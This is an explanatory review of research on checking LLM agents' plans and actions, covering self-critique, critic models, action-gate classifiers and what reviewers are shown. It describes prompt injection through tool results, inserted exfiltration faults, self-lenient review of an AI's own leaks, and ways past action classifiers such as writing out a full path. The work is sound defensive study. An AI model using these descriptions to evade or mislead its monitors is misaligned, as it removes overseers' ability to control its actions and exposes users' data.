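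In graph colouring, false alarms caused most of the harm. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. In the revision loop, it discarded correct answers and continued with worse ones until it ran out of rounds, which cut its score from 16 to 2. A false alarm in such a loop can therefore waste time and also lead the planner to replace a compliant plan with one that breaks a rule. Keeping a copy of the earlier draft doesn't help if the reviewer can't recognise that it was better.

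The column for fresh attempts shows the effect of the verdict alone. GPT-4 received the original question repeatedly, with no feedback or record of earlier answers, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. With up to 25 attempts, this did better than 15 rounds of feedback on three tasks. On Blocksworld, it kept about two-thirds of the improvement.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made little difference, but their Blocksworld results fit this less well. GPT-4 reached 60 percent when the sound verifier's feedback was only that a plan was wrong, 87 percent when the feedback included the first error, and 83 percent when it listed every error. The gap was smaller in the 2023 study, from 74 to 86 percent on 50 problems. A reviewer of plans should therefore name a fault where it can, though a wrong verdict does more harm than a correct one that lacks detail.

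### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati's group drew the conclusion that a language model should propose plans but should not have the final word on whether they are correct. Its LLM-Modulo framework works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Translators, which can also be language models, put the plan into the format that each checker needs.
3. Each checker judges one aspect, such as timing, resources or cost.
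4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The plan goes to the user or the executor once every checker of a hard constraint accepts it.

People help write the formal rules once for each type of task and help clarify the goal once for each problem. They do not take part in every round, because Kambhampati and colleagues think this would take too much of people's time.

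With VAL as the checker, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70 percent of problems in Logistics, a package delivery puzzle. It solved only about 10 percent in Mystery Blocksworld because it seldom proposed a valid plan, though every plan VAL accepted was valid under the formal rules. On a travel-planning benchmark, the framework raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate about sixfold from the 0.7 percent it had reached with the best prompting methods.

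In the framework, language models may judge soft constraints such as style, but only sound checkers may judge hard constraints. The trip's rule on staff data is a hard constraint that needs interpretation, so whoever writes the formal rules or reviews the plan has to decide what it means.

Models have become better at the translation in step 2. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), a model turned each plan into a formal description that a checking program could test. The verdicts were about 96 percent accurate with GPT-5 as the translator and about 52 percent with GPT-4o. However, some of GPT-5's descriptions passed the check without fully matching the original plan, so the program had correctly approved something other than what the agent was going to do.

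### Checking every action in turn

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, which Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, reached a more favourable conclusion. The experiments used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model writes a plan after reading the rules and, in most experiments, 16 solved examples. It then reviews the whole plan in a separate call, using the three-part routine from the first section: look up each action's conditions, check them and record the new state. If it rejects the plan, the plan and the critique are added to the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds. The model can also write five critiques and follow the majority, with a tie counting as a rejection.

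One example in the paper starts with a stack of four blocks, from top to bottom b5, b2, b1 and b4. In the first draft, the model tries to pick up b2 after placing b3 on it. The critique has recorded that move, so it finds that b2 is no longer clear and rejects the plan at step 9. In the next draft, the model tries to lift b3 out from under b5, and in the one after that, it tries to pick b1 up from the table when b1 is on b4. The critique catches both errors, then approves an eight-step plan that is valid, although the last two steps lift b1 off b4 and put it straight back.

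On 600 problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8 percent without review, 85.5 percent with self-critique and 89.3 percent with five votes. With VAL as the reviewer, it solved 91.5 percent. On a Logistics set, self-critique raised its score from 60.7 to 93.2 percent, close to the 95.0 percent it reached with VAL.

The gains from self-critique varied by task and model. On a harder set of navigation problems, self-critique added only 4 points, while VAL added almost 13. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique with voting did as well as VAL, but both reached only about 37 percent, so the planner limited the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each improved by more than 20 points on Blocksworld, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

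To find out which instructions mattered, Bohnet and colleagues removed them from the critique prompt one after another and tested each version on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks.

| Critique prompt | Final plans that were valid (percent) |
|---|---|
| Rules, three-part routine and instruction to verify each action | 79.5 |
| Rules removed | 74.4 |
| Three-part routine also removed | 64.0 |
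| Instruction to verify each action also removed | 57.5 |

The last prompt asked the model only to evaluate the plan carefully and reason through it. This version of self-critique achieved almost nothing, since about 56 percent of first drafts were valid without any review. The three deletions together lowered the share of valid plans by 22 points from 79.5 percent, and dropping "verify each action" accounts for the last 6.5 of those points. The model also made fewer calls as the prompt became vaguer, which means it approved plans sooner.

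Adding eight worked critiques and five votes raised the self-critique score to 84.6 percent. With VAL as a perfect reviewer, the loop scored 92.7 percent on a matching set of problems. Even with the full prompt, missed violations remained the most common error, and false alarms were rare. Voting can remove occasional slips, but it doesn't help if the model misreads a rule the same way every time.

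### What reconciles the studies

Bohnet and colleagues provide the best evidence for why the results differ, because they also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critique templates from Stechly's study. On the same puzzles, self-critique raised the model's score from 18.5 to 19.2 percent with problems in ordinary English and no step-by-step reasoning, and from 39.2 to 65.0 percent with a formal planning language and step-by-step reasoning. The gain therefore depended on the notation and the instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also newer than the GPT-4 used in the 2023 study, and the solved examples gave it better first drafts.

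The two groups' results are more alike than their conclusions. In both sets of Blocksworld experiments, self-critique improved on the first draft but did less well than VAL. The DeepMind results mainly show that a model reviews plans much better when it has to write down its checks. This also partly addresses the retrieval objection, because the model answers a series of small questions, such as whether anything is on top of b2, instead of judging a twelve-step plan all at once.

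The same approach helped with route planning. In *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model first turned the user's request into a structured statement of the problem and then checked its route against that statement. Across 800 runs, 95.38 percent of the routes satisfied the constraints, compared with 85.63 percent when the researchers removed the check, so there were about two-thirds fewer invalid routes with the check. Without the structured statement, the model could only follow a general instruction such as "check the solution against the constraints".

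All these tasks have precise rules. In Blocksworld, a block either has something on top of it or it doesn't, so the reviewer can check each condition definitively. Company policies are seldom this precise. A model could check whether each step of the trip plan sends out staff data, but the policy may not specify whether a traveller's dietary requirements count. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that where no exact check exists, a model's verdict is an approximate judgement. Selecting answers by that judgement raises their average quality but does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Developers should therefore not expect the 89.3 percent from Blocksworld to carry over to a policy on privacy or consent.

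### Self-critique in newer models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have changed what self-critique can add. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. They define a verifier's gain as the share of approved answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60 percent of a model's answers are correct, and 75 percent of the ones it approves are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

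The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more, and they tended to approve a larger share of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models had already done much of the checking. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73 percent from the DeepSeek reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from two older families. If so, an error in the final answer has often survived one check already, and the same model is likely to miss it again.

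These built-in checks may not correct much either. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight models did after reaching a first candidate answer. Usually less than 2 percent of their later reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits where the rules were explicit. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, they asked five models to answer a question and then revisit their answer. One task was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every logical condition on a list holds, much as a plan must satisfy every rule. The second pass raised accuracy from 60.7 to 82.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from 75.6 to 93.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97 to 100 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On average, it removed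 about two-thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of the answers from right to wrong.

Results were worse on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. Within that benchmark, the models improved more on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify. Stav and colleagues asked the models for a revised answer rather than a verdict, so some of the improvement may come from a second try. They also don't report a miss rate.

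Self-critique has worked less well for checking individual actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had the same model approve or reject each action before it ran, and executing an action whose requirements were not met ended the run. With this check, 66 percent of runs on solvable tasks ended that way, compared with 67 percent without it. Another 15 percent ran out of permitted calls, up from 0.6 percent, because rejected proposals counted towards the limit. The reviewing call received the same history as the acting call and couldn't look up the current state, so it had no new information. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, none of which is a reasoning model.

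None of these studies reports how often a current reasoning model approves its own invalid plans. The old benchmarks can hardly measure this any more. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97 percent of problems on four standard sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without any added review. At that rate, 600 problems would yield only about 18 invalid plans on which to test the reviewer.

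## Separate critic models

A planner that misreads a rule when writing a plan can make the same mistake when checking it, so designers often use a separate critic model for the check.

### Why designers separate the roles

A planner has to finish the job and obey the constraints, and these aims can conflict. Developers train and prompt agents mainly to finish the job. Dropping the van would keep the trip within $4,000 but make the plan look incomplete, so a planner trained with rewards for complete itineraries will tend to keep the van. A critic's developer can reward it for correct verdicts alone, whether or not the trip is booked.

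In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompt the agent to call every tool the task needs and not to ask the user follow-up questions. They prompt a separate critic model to judge only whether the task is acceptable and whether the next action is safe and serves the user's intent.

Separation also has practical advantages. A critic only needs to read the plan, so it works with a planner whose inner workings are secret. It can also be much smaller than the planner. As JevAct showed, a designer can have code check sums and dates and use the critic only for questions of interpretation.

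A critic rewarded only for catching violations would learn to reject every plan, so its training also has to penalise false alarms. Even as a separate model, the critic may misread a rule in the same way as the agent if the two had similar training.

A critic's reply can have up to four parts. For step 4 of the trip plan, they might be:

- a verdict: reject the plan
- a named rule: send no staff data outside the company
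- a reason: passport numbers are staff data, and the travel agency is an outside firm
- a repair: have each traveller enter the number on the airline's own site

The software that starts the executor needs only the critic's verdict, but the planner also needs the reason for a rejection, and a suggested repair may save a round of revision. A critic can get any of the three wrong independently of the others. If it correctly rejects a plan but gives the wrong reason, the planner may change a harmless step and leave the violation in place.

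### Critics that work from a prompt

A prompted critic is a general-purpose model that receives instructions for reviewing but no special training. Hua, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *TrustAgent*, built an early one with GPT-4. They collected safety rules into a written "constitution", which ranges from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to a ban on returning unused chemicals to their original container. The paper describes the critic as inspecting plans, but it works as an action gate. For each action that the agent proposes, the system goes through these steps:

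1. A search program retrieves the five rules most relevant to the task and the steps so far.
2. The critic decides whether each rule applies.
3. If a rule applies, the critic decides whether the action, taken together with the earlier ones, breaks it.
4. If so, the critic names the rule, explains the violation and discusses a revision with the agent.
5. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the system halts the task.

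In one of the paper's training examples, a user who urgently needs money asks an agent to sell five bitcoins below the market price, and the agent enters a price of zero. The criticism cites the rule that a sale price must be reasonable, explains the likely loss, and suggests a price closer to the market price. It contains all four parts of a full reply.

On medical tasks, the critic alone, which ran on GPT-4, raised a GPT-3.5 agent's average safety score from 0.76 to 2.04 on a scale from 0 to 3. A GPT-4 agent's safety score fell from 2.65 to 2.40 and its helpfulness score fell from 1.60 to 1.30, so the critic did not visibly help an agent built on the same model. These scores are weak evidence about violations the critic missed, because GPT-4 also assigned the scores and the test set had only 70 tasks across five fields. Halting a task early may also have raised its safety score without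 fixing the plan.

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues tested critics on whole plans in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025). The plans were records of people doing household tasks in a simulator, with mistakes such as switching off a microwave that was never on. The critic, which they call a judge, had to copy out each action, explain what it did and say whether the goal required it. It marked unnecessary actions for removal and then listed any missing ones. A second model edited the plan accordingly, and the judge reviewed the new version, for up to five rounds.

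The table compares the judges' findings with human annotations, in percent. The ranges cover four different models in the editing role.

| Judge | Faults caught, one review | Objections that were correct, one review | Faults caught, revision loop | Objections that were correct, revision loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80 | 93 | 85–90 | 80–91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 100 | 62–68 | 98–100 |
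| Gemini 2.5 | 74 | 90 | 84–89 | 96–99 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74 | 85 | 75–81 | 89–93 |

A simple rule-based program caught only 22 percent of the faults. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of editing model. DeepSeek-R1 almost never flagged a good step as faulty, but it missed about a third of the faults whichever model did the editing.

The judges were good at spotting contradictions and irrelevant objects. They struggled when the relevant steps were far apart, for example when someone picked up an object long before using it. In a plan for setting a table, a judge also flagged an error when the person picked up a second plate, apparently because it treated this as a repeat of the first pick-up. Trouble with distant steps could also matter for a budget, because the purchases that together exceed it may be spread across a long plan.

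The loop brought 96.5 percent of plans to their final form within three rounds. It stops when the judge flags no more faults, so a final plan may still contain faults the judge missed. The faults in the study were redundant, contradictory or missing steps, so the results don't show how well the judges would enforce a ban or a spending limit.

Google has deployed a critic for whole plans in its coding agent, Jules. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent that reviews every plan that doesn't need human intervention and refines it before Jules runs any code. Google reports that task failure rates fell by 9.5 percent. If that is a relative reduction, an agent that used to fail 200 of 1,000 tasks would now fail 181.

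The figure measures task success, not compliance with rules. A critic could reach it by catching omissions such as a missing test update, and still approve a plan that edits a file the user had declared off limits. Google doesn't report how often the critic misses such violations, which matters especially because no person reads these plans before Jules carries them out.

### Training a critic on inserted faults

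To train a critic, a developer needs many labelled examples of bad plans, but real ones are rare and seldom public. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, produced their own with a system called AuraGen, which works in three stages:

1. A language model receives a description of a setting, its tools and some constraints. It writes a plausible user request and a harmless plan to fulfil it.
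2. AuraGen picks one of eight types of risk, such as a privacy violation or a financial loss, and one of four ways to insert it. A language model rewrites the plan accordingly.
3. Another model scores the result on five criteria, including whether the later steps still make sense and whether the fault matches its label. A small classifier uses the scores to keep or discard the plan.

Applied to the corrected trip plan, the four ways of inserting a fault might look like this:

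| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Change one step | The agent buys a non-refundable fare without asking |
| Replace several steps in a row | The agent exports the staff directory and uploads it to a public site |
| Abandon the task partway | After buying the flights, the agent sends the remaining money to an unknown account |
| Take a detour but keep the last step | The agent emails the passport numbers to an agency, then rents the van as planned |

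A reviewer who looks only at the outcome would miss the detour, because the plan still ends as the user expects.

Huang and colleagues used about 20,000 of these plans to train Safiron, a critic based on a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Safiron reads a whole plan and returns a verdict, a risk type and a short explanation. An optional adapter, also a trained model, first converts plans from different agent systems into a common format.

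The training had two stages. Safiron first learned to imitate correct answers. It then produced its own answers, and the training program rewarded each one:

- 1 point for approving a harmless plan, or for rejecting a risky plan and naming the right risk type
- 0.5 points for rejecting a risky plan but naming the wrong type
- 0 points for a wrong verdict

The second stage used a method called group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same plan. If an answer earns reward r, its advantage is

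A = (r − m) / s

where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The program then adjusts Safiron to make answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely.

Safiron's explanations earned no reward, because scoring them would have required another model and made training too expensive. Huang and colleagues found that the explanations improved anyway as Safiron got better at naming risk types.

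Training became unstable when the second stage used only plans that Safiron had previously got wrong, so the team mixed in plans it had got right. The balance between harmless and risky plans mattered more than the total number. Going from three harmless plans for every risky one to four risky plans for every harmless one raised the detection rate for risky plans by 15 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 plans often added only 2 to 5 points.

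### How Safiron compared with general models

Huang and colleagues built Pre-Exec Bench to test critics on whole plans. It contains 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight open models wrote the plans and inserted the faults, using the same four methods as AuraGen. Three human reviewers then checked each pair of harmless and risky plans, and the team kept only those that all three approved.

The paper reports overall accuracy and the share of risky plans caught, which it calls "precision". We can calculate the false alarm rate from these figures and the number of plans in each group. Safiron judged 94.9 percent of all 1,672 plans correctly, or about 1,587. It caught 97.3 percent of the risky plans, or about 653. That leaves 934 correct approvals among the 1,001 harmless plans, so there were about 67 false alarms. The table shows the same calculation for five of the general models, with all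 figures in percent.

| Critic | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Right risk type, among risky plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9 | 2.7 | 7 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2 | 39.8 | 31 | 24.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3 | 20.7 | 49 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 17.8 | 54 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8 | 2.2 | 92 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5 | 42.5 | 1.0 | 95 | 35.5 |

GPT-5 missed fewer violations than Safiron, but only because it rejected nearly every plan. Rejecting every plan would have given an accuracy of 40.1 percent, and approving every plan would have given 59.9 percent. None of the twelve general models in the comparison did much better than that. The widely used safety filters Llama Guard 3 and LlamaFirewall also scored below 60 percent, although their developers did not design them to review plans.

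Safiron's second training stage shifted its errors in a similar direction, but by less. After the first stage, Safiron missed 6.1 percent of the risky plans and raised false alarms on about 3 percent of the harmless ones. The second stage reduced the miss rate to 2.7 percent but roughly doubled the false alarm rate.

Safiron's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. It both caught the fault and named the right risk type for about 63 percent of the risky plans. A planner that relied on the named risk type to repair its plan would often have tried to fix the wrong problem.

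Several features of the test favour Safiron. Unlike the general models, it had trained on faults inserted in the same four ways. Inserted faults can also make a critic look better than it is, even without such training. Huang and colleagues say they kept Pre-Exec Bench out of all training, but they trained AuraGen's final filter on decisions to keep or discard plans from the benchmark. This probably had little effect, since the filter raised accuracy only from 93.9 to 95.1 percent in a preliminary experiment.

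The test also had a much higher proportion of risky plans than ordinary use probably would. If 20 of 1,000 plans broke a rule, a critic with Safiron's error rates would catch 19 of them and raise about 66 false alarms.

In a smaller test, human experts inserted the faults. The test covered two multi-agent systems, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each. With the adapter, Safiron judged more than 90 percent of the plans correctly, somewhat below its score on the main benchmark. This suggests that it had learned more than the patterns in the output of the models that wrote its training data. However, all these tests concern eight general types of risk, not rules that a particular user has stated. Safiron could recognise a plan that wastes money, but the results don't show whether it would enforce a $4,000 limit.

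### Repairing a rejected step

A critic can correctly reject an action and still leave the user's task unfinished. Suppose the trip agent opens a hotel's page and finds hidden instructions to email the passport numbers to a stranger. If the agent proposes that email, a critic should stop it, but the agent still needs to find the user a hotel.

Sun and colleagues found that existing critics handled such cases badly. The critics detected an average of 58.57 percent of prompt injection attacks, but a warning in the agent's context did not reliably change what it did next. Fewer than 37.26 percent of the detected attacks failed, and the agent almost never completed the user's original task.

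Their own system, TRIAD, adds a third verdict to "approve" and "reject". It is an action gate, so its "plan" is the agent's statement of its next step. The system works as follows:

1. The agent explains its next step and proposes a call to a tool.
2. The critic, Tri-Guard, reads the user's request, the history, the proposal and the list of tools. It writes short notes on the user's intent, the agent's reasoning, the effect of the action, its fit with the user's goal, and any suspicious instructions in earlier tool results.
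3. Tri-Guard ends with "proceed", "update" or "refuse".
4. "Proceed" runs the call, while "refuse" makes the agent decline the whole task. "Update" sends the notes back to the agent, which proposes another step for Tri-Guard to check.
5. If three updates don't produce an approved step, TRIAD ends the run without carrying out the latest proposal.

The last step is stricter than JevAct's, which lets a proposal through unchecked when its revisions run out. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a similar action gate for agents that operate a computer. The gate gives a brief reason for each rejection and allows two retries.

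Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard from Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. They ran agents on 5,288 tasks and had GPT-5.4 write notes and a verdict for each run. They discarded any verdict that disagreed with the label they had assigned based on the task and the agent's tool calls, then trained the Qwen model on the rest.

The table shows the results for attacks hidden in tool results, averaged over four agents, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures are percentages of test cases.

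| Setup | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 69.0 | 41.5 | 3.6 |
| TRIAD with untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 5.4 | 26.5 | 53.2 |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 7.8 | 72.7 | 16.1 |

The untrained critic often stopped attacks by making the agent abandon its task. Training the critic to request a repair instead nearly tripled the share of completed tasks, but let slightly more attacks through.

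Of 1,885 "update" verdicts, 93.4 percent led to a final decision after one more revision, and only 2.5 percent reached the revision limit. These figures don't measure how often repairs succeeded, because a final decision could also be a refusal.

TRIAD also raised false alarms. On a separate set of harmless tasks, the four agents refused an average of 1.6 percent without a critic and 15.6 percent with Tri-Guard. As with Safiron, the results concern general safety. The attacks in the table were instructions to use the attacker's tools, and the study did not test limits or bans set by a user.

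Sun and colleagues also tried Safiron as the critic inside TRIAD, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. Hidden attacks still succeeded in 61.1 percent of cases, compared with 99.5 percent without a critic and 6.1 percent with Tri-Guard. Safiron wasn't trained for this task. *StepGuard* (2026) points out that AuraGen labels whole plans and doesn't model the results an agent receives after each action, which is where these attacks were hidden. A critic that reviews plans well may therefore do poorly as an action gate.

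### Comparing critics with formal rules

Human labels and GPT-4's scores can be wrong. The action-gate experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used an exact standard instead. A validator checked every action against a hidden formal model that determined whether the action was permitted at that moment. The critic was a second call to the agent's own model. It reviewed both proposed actions and claims that the task was finished, and wrote a short critique before each verdict.

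The critic often approved actions that the formal rules forbade. Roughly 106 of the 160 runs on solvable tasks ended with a forbidden action, and the critic must have approved each of those actions because the environment received only approved ones.

The paper reports how each run ended but doesn't count individual verdicts, so it gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate per action. Some of the rejections may have been correct, but they did not lead to more completed tasks. The success rate fell from 40 to 35 percent for GPT-4o and from 7.5 percent to zero for GPT-4o-mini. It stayed the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash and fell slightly for its smaller version. None of these differences was statistically significant.

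The critic did no better on tasks that had no solution. In the 40 runs on such tasks, the correct response was to report that the goal was impossible. The agents did so in five runs without a critic and in none with one. The results don't show whether the agents stopped making this claim or the critic rejected it.

The critic's instructions may explain part of the failure. The critic had to judge whether the move was safe and valid, but it wasn't told to look up each requirement and check it in turn, a step that had made a large difference in the experiments by Bohnet and colleagues. The critic also depended on what the agent had already looked up, and the agents checked the current state before only 6.7 percent of their actions.

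Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a sound validator that stops forbidden actions before they run. In their test environment, this would have turned every fatal violation into an error message and given the agent another chance. They did not test whether the agents would have used that chance well.

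## What the reviewer is shown

A reviewer can approve a plan under one prompt and reject the same plan under another. Whoever writes the prompt decides whether the plan looks like the reviewer's own work, whether the reviewer sees the planner's reasons, and which rules and facts come with the plan. Most of the evidence comes from reviews of single actions or finished texts, but writing a prompt for a plan reviewer involves the same decisions.

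### Whose plan it appears to be

The simplest way to add a review is to ask the planner a follow-up question, such as "How risky is that plan?" This can also take the least computation, because the computer can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. The plan then appears in the conversation as the planner's own earlier reply.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that this makes the model more lenient. They tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks and compared three formats:

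- **Fresh context:** a new conversation starts with a user's message that contains the action, and the model rates it.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

In one task, models repaired software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC. Pick one working patch and one failing patch at random, and let their ratings be r₁ and r₀. Then

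AUROC = P(r₁ > r₀) + ½ P(r₁ = r₀)

An AUROC of 1 means that every working patch gets a higher rating than every failing one, and random ratings score 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance of rating a failing patch above a working one rose from about 1 in 100 in a fresh context to about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format. Most of the drop in AUROC came from higher ratings for failing patches, which are the ones a reviewer needs to catch.

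In another task, which tested security, the researchers planted code comments written to look like maintainers' instructions to do something unsafe. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

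In a fresh context, telling a model "you wrote this" or "another model wrote this" about a patch usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. When Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason, the bias did not consistently shrink with more reasoning.

A developer can easily overlook this bias, because reviewers are usually tested on a fixed set of actions. If another model wrote those actions, the bias often disappears, even when the prompt presents them as the reviewer's own. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 in both self-attributed formats when it rated GPT-5's patches. In some computer-use scenarios, though, ratings shifted even when the model had not generated the action. A developer who relied on the 0.99 score would expect near-perfect reviews and might set the approval threshold accordingly. More bad patches would then get through once the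 agent started rating its own. A realistic test has the model review work it has just produced.

Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, not long jobs with many turns. Their remedy is simple: copy the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict, which the same model can still give. The critic that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested received the agent's full history, so this bias may have contributed to its poor results, although nobody has checked.

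### Whether to show the planner's reasons

Suppose the trip planner adds an explanation to step 4, saying that the agency needs the passport numbers to issue the tickets and already handles the company's bookings. Both statements may be true, but neither shows that the company allows the email.

Anthropic removes such explanations, and the rest of the agent's prose, from the input to the classifier that gates actions in Claude Code's "auto mode". It does this so that the agent can't cause the classifier to make a bad decision with a claim such as "this target is definitely agent-owned". It also removes tool results, to defend against prompt injection. The classifier still receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

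Anthropic compared three versions of the input:

| What the classifier received | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, agent's prose and tool results | Worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request |
| Tool calls only | Fewest missed violations, but it blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |

This evidence is limited. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and its set of real overeager actions contains only 52 cases. The first version also added both the agent's prose and the tool results, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the agent's reasons alone did.

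Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how explanations affect a model's judgment, though with questions about images instead of plans. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7 percent with a plain justification and 28.6 percent with a step-by-step rationale. Deliberately persuasive arguments lowered the rate no further than these ordinary explanations, to 29.9 percent. Generic text that did not support the specific answer did not have this effect.

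The explanations also made the models reject fewer correct answers. With a plain justification, the rate of wrongful rejections fell from 23.3 to 12.6 percent. On average, the models became more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a plan reviewer, this would mean fewer false alarms but more missed violations. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient in the main test.

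Removing the agent's prose and tool results also removes information about where a detail came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a query or made the name up. Similarly, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks a forced delete if the target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in its input. The agent can get past the block by writing out the full path, which lets the classifier judge the actual target.

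Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts while still withholding the agent's prose. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also describes a check on whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository, since an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public. An update that mainly added more context of this kind cut the miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12 to 7 percent.

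OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an action gate that receives the user's messages and the agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The gate can also run read-only checks. It could trace "job abc123" to the query that returned that job ID, but the agent's claims and any instructions hidden in the outputs can reach it too. *Auto-review* reports that testers misled the gate into approving commands that the user had not approved, but doesn't identify which part of the input was responsible.

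Plans are harder to clean up than tool calls because they are written in prose. For example, the step "email the passport numbers to our approved travel agency" includes the claim that the agency is approved. Separate fields for the action, the recipient and the data would leave less room for such claims, and a program could check whether the agency is approved.

### Whether to show the rules and the facts

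A critic also needs something to compare the plan with. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges with and without the material a text was supposed to respect. In one case, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. A judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, the judge pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

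The team then tested three judges on 1,100 claims, some supported by a document and some not. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the document than the cheapest did with it.

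A better model can't fully solve this problem, because some cases differ only in facts that are missing from the prompt. Two companies' agents might write the same step 4 when only one company has authorised the agency to receive passport numbers. If the critic's prompt is identical in both cases, a critic that always gives the same answer to the same prompt must be wrong in one of them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) uses such pairs. In 140 of its 142 tasks, the starting text is the same in both versions, so a reviewer has to look up the state of the system to judge both correctly.

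### When feedback makes the result worse

In a revision loop, a critic that isn't shown the rules can be worse than no critic. Kumar and colleagues had two small models write 1,080 responses to instructions with constraints on things like length or keywords. The models revised their responses after different kinds of feedback, and a program counted how many constraints the results satisfied.

| Feedback | Constraints satisfied (percent) |
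|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 84 |
| From a judge that saw only the response | 70 |
| An instruction to revise, with no criticism | 87 |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88 |
| An exact list of the failed constraints | 90 |

The judge that saw only the response led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had flagged a constraint that the response already satisfied. The other 146 broke as a side effect of other changes. In a smaller test with three rounds, the share of satisfied constraints fell in every round, from 85.1 to 68.3 percent overall.

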